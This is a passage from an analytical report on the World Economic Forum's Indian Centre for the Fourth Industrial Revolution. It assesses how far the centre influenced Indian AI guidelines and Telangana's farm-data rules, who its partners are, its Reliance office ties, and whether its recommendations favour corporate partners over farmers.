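### The case for quiet influence

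A supporter of the centre could object that policy influence rarely shows in the law or the budget, which come too late in the process to reveal the centre's contribution. The organiser of a workshop helps decide which experts attend and which problems they discuss. An early draft gives everyone else a starting point, and officials may keep its structure while changing most of the words. Years later, in another post, they may use what they learned at the workshop without citing it.

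The responsible AI papers make this argument plausible, because the centre organised a consultation before NITI Aayog had a draft and Forum staff stayed involved until the final versions. Telangana's farm-data rules are stronger evidence, because the centre wrote a draft that the state then issued. Both cases show that the centre can get close to policy drafting, but not that it shaped the national rules MeitY wrote later.

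Similar wording would not prove the Forum's influence either. The principles paper of 2021 and MeitY's Guidelines of 2025 each have seven principles, and both include safety, fairness and accountability, but the Guidelines adapted theirs from a report by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who chaired the drafting committee for the Guidelines, had contributed to the NITI Aayog papers. If any ideas passed from those papers to the Guidelines, he is a more direct route than the Forum.

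The centre's influence on data sharing is also hard to establish. In the interview with MIT SMR India, Kaushik called for a way to open up companies' private data to AI developers, with consent and with checks on anonymity and use. His model was the account aggregator, an Indian arrangement through which people can consent to share their financial records, and which the central bank had regulated for years. If MeitY introduced such a system, the centre could point to Kaushik's proposal, but the ministry could also have got the idea from the bank, technology companies or its own staff.

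Officials' attendance at a launch is even weaker evidence. It shows that they thought the event worth attending, and perhaps that they liked the report. Krishnan may have praised the playbooks because they changed MeitY's plans, because they matched plans it already had, or because the ministry was a co-host.

The centre's official contacts have changed, though its list of partners doesn't show what came of them. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence for Agriculture Innovation* (2021) named NITI Aayog among the collaborators on AI4AI. In June 2026 the Forum listed MeitY, the Principal Scientific Adviser and the ministries for agriculture, civil aviation and small business as partners of the centre, but not NITI Aayog. That fits the transfer of AI policy to MeitY, and it would make sense for the centre to work with the body now in charge.

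The partner list does not prove that NITI Aayog has withdrawn. The World Economic Forum's page about the centre still describes NITI Aayog as the coordinator, and NITI Aayog praised Saagu Baagu as recently as November 2025. The list doesn't give each organisation's role, or when it joined or left. MeitY's inclusion shows that the centre has access to the ministry with the most power over Indian AI policy, but not that the ministry has changed a rule on the centre's advice.

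## Do the criticisms of Forum-led governance apply to it?

The criticisms apply only in part. Critics of the Forum fear that unelected groups will take decisions away from governments, but C4IR India has not done that. Complaints about who takes part and how little outsiders can see fit it much better. Companies make up more than half of its partners, no farmers' union is among them, and the terms for its office in a Reliance business park are not public. There is no direct evidence that companies have shaped its advice.

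### Who chooses the stakeholders?

The argument about legitimacy predates the Indian centre. *Multi-Stakeholder Governance* (Gleckman, 2016) criticised the Global Redesign Initiative, a project the Forum began in 2009 to design a new system of global governance. Harris Gleckman had worked on transnational corporations at the United Nations, where only governments vote. Over 18 months the Forum set up 40 councils of executives, officials, academics and others, whose proposals filled most of a 600-page report. Under the plan, companies, governments and civil-society groups that agreed on an approach could take the lead on a global problem without waiting for every country. Governments could approve the result afterwards or defer to it.

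Gleckman objects mainly to how members are selected. Governments decide who represents them at the UN, but the Forum's own staff chose the members of its councils. He argued that sponsors of such groups tend to invite people who already agree with them and leave out people the outcome is likely to harm. The group then defines the problem, sometimes so narrowly that a market solution looks best. The public has no clear way to challenge the group's proposals, and the group's members have no duty to pay for them or carry them out.

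He traced this to the management theory that Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, set out in 1971. Schwab's diagram put the company in the middle, with owners, creditors, customers and suppliers around it, and gave "government and society" a single place between them.

Gleckman was writing about global institutions, two years before C4IR India opened. He was also much more worried about groups that govern in place of governments than about groups that advise them, and the Indian centre only advises.

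His point about defining the problem does apply here. AI4AI started from the obstacles that technology companies face in serving smallholders, and its plan is for the state to remove them. A farmers' union would probably have started elsewhere, perhaps with debt or traders' power to set prices, though its answer could still have included digital advice.

### Why governments might listen

Governments can ignore the Forum, which is the usual reply to Gleckman, but they often don't. In *Constructing business authority in global governance*, the political scientists Calmettes and Pfister (2025) try to explain why, starting from the difference between power and authority. A large technology company has power because it has money, data and engineers, but it has authority only when others accept that it should help to govern.

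Their explanation borrows from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used "capital" for any resource that brings power in a particular setting. Capital becomes "symbolic" when people stop seeing it as a private advantage and treat it as legitimate competence. According to Calmettes and Pfister, the Forum helps companies make their capital symbolic. It seats executives beside presidents at Davos, the UN recognises it as a link between business and government, and it publishes rankings and reports that officials use.

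Two ideas make business leadership seem natural. The first, multistakeholderism, implies that problems are best solved with companies taking part. The second, the Fourth Industrial Revolution, presents technological upheaval as inevitable and implies that governments can only adapt, preferably with help from the companies that own the technology. Some economists deny that there is a fourth revolution and see recent digital technology as a continuation of the third.

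Calmettes and Pfister cite the declaration of the July 2018 BRICS summit as one example of governments relying on the idea. India belongs to BRICS, so its government had endorsed the Forum's vocabulary three months before the centre opened. But a government can attach a phrase to a policy it has already chosen, and India's later record does not look like deference. MeitY, for instance, adapted the principles in its AI guidelines from a committee of the central bank. The article classes the Forum's centres as business networks, but it does not examine what the Indian one has done.

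Ethnographic research supports part of this account. In *Discreet Power*, Garsten and Sörbom drew on four years of intermittent fieldwork at Davos and other Forum events, some of which they could follow only from nearby cafés and hotel bars. They call the Forum's method "discretionary governance", meaning quiet influence that the Forum and its members use as they see fit and that escapes ordinary democratic controls. They also recorded a good defence from the president of a business association, who said the Forum was not a place for making decisions but "an idea distributor".

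In India, that defence mostly holds. When the Government of Telangana invited companies to expand the Saagu Baagu farming project, it required them to get official approval before using a business model. It also kept the right to reject any bid or cancel the process, so voters who dislike the results know which government is responsible.

Outsiders can't tell what the Forum contributed to Telangana's farm-data rules, because there is no public record of which passages of the centre's draft survived in the state's version or who commented on the draft. A government's freedom to refuse advice is a weaker safeguard when nobody outside can see what the advice was. Publishing the drafts and the comments would answer much of this criticism and cost very little.

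### The partners

The centre's partner list for June 2026, in the World Economic Forum's report on the network, has 91 entries. Sorted by type, they look like this:

| Type of partner | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 49 | Amazon, Bayer, Microsoft, Reliance Industries |
| Central and state government | 14 | MeitY, Telangana, Uttar Pradesh |
| Foundations and non-profits | 7 | Gates Foundation, Digital Green, Wadhwani AI |
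| State-owned companies | 6 | IndianOil, NTPC, SBI |
| International bodies | 4 | World Bank Group, UN Women |
| Industry associations | 3 | CII, NASSCOM, GSMA |
| Universities and research institutes | 3 | Indian Institute of Science |
| Other centres in the network | 3 | Israel, Malaysia, Serbia |
| Unclear | 2 | "Global Technology", "India SP" |

Private companies account for 54% of the entries. Including state-owned companies and industry associations raises the share to 64%. Amazon and its cloud business, AWS, have separate entries, so the number of distinct companies is slightly lower.

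No farmers' union, trade union or digital-rights group appears on the list. In farming, it includes companies that sell seeds, pesticides or fertiliser (Bayer, UPL and Yara), buy farm produce (PepsiCo and Heritage Foods) or lend to the sector (Rabobank). Digital Green works closely with farmers and CGIAR does research for them, but farmers don't elect either to speak for them. The Serbian centre's list also has many companies and public bodies, but it includes a patients' group, the Patient Forum of Serbia. So the network's rules don't appear to stop a centre from including the people its work affects.

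A partner list is crude evidence because one entry may represent years of joint work and another a single workshop. The centre may also have consulted unions without calling them partners. Still, a union that attends one consultation has less chance to influence the agenda than a company with a continuing relationship.

### Reliance and the office

When Reliance Industries announced the centre in January 2018, it said the project would tie in with the government's Digital India and Startup India programmes, according to Zee News' *World Economic Forum ties up with Centre, RIL*. The caption of an image that Reliance supplied to an online archive, Jio Institute's *World Economic Forum sets up Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2022), describes the centre as a partnership with the company. Yet the World Economic Forum's launch statement in October 2018 named NITI Aayog and two state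 governments but did not mention Reliance.

The centre's address is Building 1, Reliance Corporate Park, in Navi Mumbai. The trade publication ElectronicsB2B, citing the Economic Times, reported that the Forum had signed an agreement with Maharashtra for a "multi-million-dollar" centre in that city, but did not report who would pay for it. No published document shows whether rent is charged, or how much.

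Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, also sits on the Forum's Board of Trustees, according to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026). So do the heads of three other partners of the Indian centre: Julie Sweet of Accenture, Jim Hagemann Snabe of Siemens and Ajay Banga of the World Bank. These ties matter more in India than in Rwanda or Azerbaijan, where a host ministry stands between the centre and the Forum's board.

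None of this shows that Reliance or any other partner influenced what the centre wrote. A company can provide an office for the prestige, and 26 trustees are unlikely to edit reports on chilli farming. Proving influence would require more specific evidence, such as a draft that changed after a partner objected to it. Not publishing the lease is a failure of disclosure that the Forum could quickly correct.

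### Whose interests do the recommendations serve?

Another way to look for influence is to compare what the centre recommends with what its contributors sell. The main outside contributor to its October 2025 small-business playbook was BCG X, part of a consulting group on the centre's partner list. The playbook proposes trial centres, readiness indexes and product marketplaces, all of which would tend to increase demand for AI. That would benefit consultants who advise on AI and partners that sell it, such as Microsoft, Google and SAP.

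The playbook's recommendations do overlap with suppliers' interests, but that proves little, because almost any serious plan to help small firms use AI would create customers for somebody. The firms' owners might benefit too, especially if the vetting kept bad products out. A better test would be whether the playbook recommends measures that cost suppliers money, such as a duty to compensate a shop whose AI system failed.

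AI4AI allows a similar comparison and shows in more detail what companies stand to gain. In its 2023 invitation, the Government of Telangana matched each kind of public support to a business problem. It said that testing by the state agricultural university would reduce commercial risk, and that access to government field staff would open new markets at lower cost, "positively impacting revenues, and profitability". Farm-technology companies on the partner list, such as CropIn, would have reason to favour this design.

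Companies also had to find their own funding and accept full liability for their projects. The invitation's stated aims included affordable services, but none of its ten criteria for judging bids concerned the price farmers would pay. The criteria covered experience, previous results and the number of farmers a company proposed to reach. A start-up leading a bid needed a project that had already reached 10,000 farmers, and a larger company needed two that had reached 50,000, which favoured established businesses.

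That is a fair criticism of the expansion plan, but only indirectly of the Forum, because Telangana issued the invitation and may have chosen the criteria without advice from the centre. The comparison does show that the centre's farming model aligns with its partners' commercial interests. Including a farmers' representative is most useful in such cases, because nobody else involved has a strong reason to ask about the price.

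### Changes at the top in Geneva

The Forum's leadership changed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, but there is no public sign that this affected the Indian centre. Schwab left the board in April 2025, and the former Nestlé chief executive Peter Brabeck-Letmathe became interim chairman, Asianet Newsable reported. That August, Larry Fink of BlackRock and André Hoffmann of Roche took over as interim co-chairs, according to The National (2025). The Forum's president, Børge Brende, resigned in February 2026, weeks after the Forum began investigating his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Arab News' *CEO of World Economic Forum quits after Epstein ties scrutinized* (2026)). Brende has said he did not know of Epstein's criminal past. On 4 December 2026 the board voted to offer the chair to Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, from the second half of March 2027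 (Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026)). The World Economic Forum reported in September 2026 that its 15-member India team had widened its portfolio over the previous year. The centre's former head, Purushottam Kaushik, no longer appears on the staff page, but nothing published connects this with the changes in the Forum's leadership.

### Who controls the farm data?

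India's best-known dispute over farm records concerns AgriStack, the central government's programme to link farmers' digital identities to data about their land and crops. Farmers' organisations and digital-rights groups have objected to giving companies access to such records. Their objection is relevant to C4IR India because it drafted Telangana's rules for sharing farm data. However, these groups are criticising Indian policy rather than the Forum, and AgriStack is not a C4IR India project.

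The worry is partly about bargaining power. A lender that knows what a farmer owes, or a trader who knows how badly a farmer needs to sell, can set harder terms. It is also about consent, since a farmer who needs a loan or a crop forecast may agree to whatever terms appear on the screen.

Telangana's exchange, ADeX, avoided the worst form of this problem at first because its datasets contained no personal information. A district's rainfall or soil data does not reveal anyone's debts. A public exchange can even weaken large companies by giving start-ups and farmers' cooperatives information that only a big buyer could otherwise afford to collect.

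But data about a whole district can shift bargaining power. The Government of Telangana listed services it hoped companies would offer, including forecasts of supply and prices before the season begins. It expected better market information to raise both farmers' returns and traders' revenues. Both could rise if less of the crop went to waste, but if traders gained only by timing their purchases better, that money would come from farmers.

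The same list includes personalised loans that use data and AI to assess a customer's credit, and insurance with digital enrolment. Those services need records about identifiable people, even if the companies collect them directly rather than through ADeX. The AgriStack objection therefore applies more to the state's plans than to the first release of data.

Telangana's framework has consent rules for personal data, but their value depends on how well they work in villages. In the Saagu Baagu pilot, IDinsight found that farmers poorly understood what they were agreeing to. That study came a year before the framework, so it is evidence of a problem the new rules need to fix, not evidence that they have failed. Yet Telangana's measures of success for the expanded project covered yields, income, water use and the number of women farmers reached, but not consent or complaints about data.

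The World Economic Forum does not control Saagu Baagu. Three state departments and the state farm university make up the body that oversees it, and neither the centre nor farmers have a seat. In 2018 the Forum promised that farmer organisations would help design a data platform in Maharashtra. Telangana's project got much further than Maharashtra's, but it did not give farmers a formal say in how it was run.
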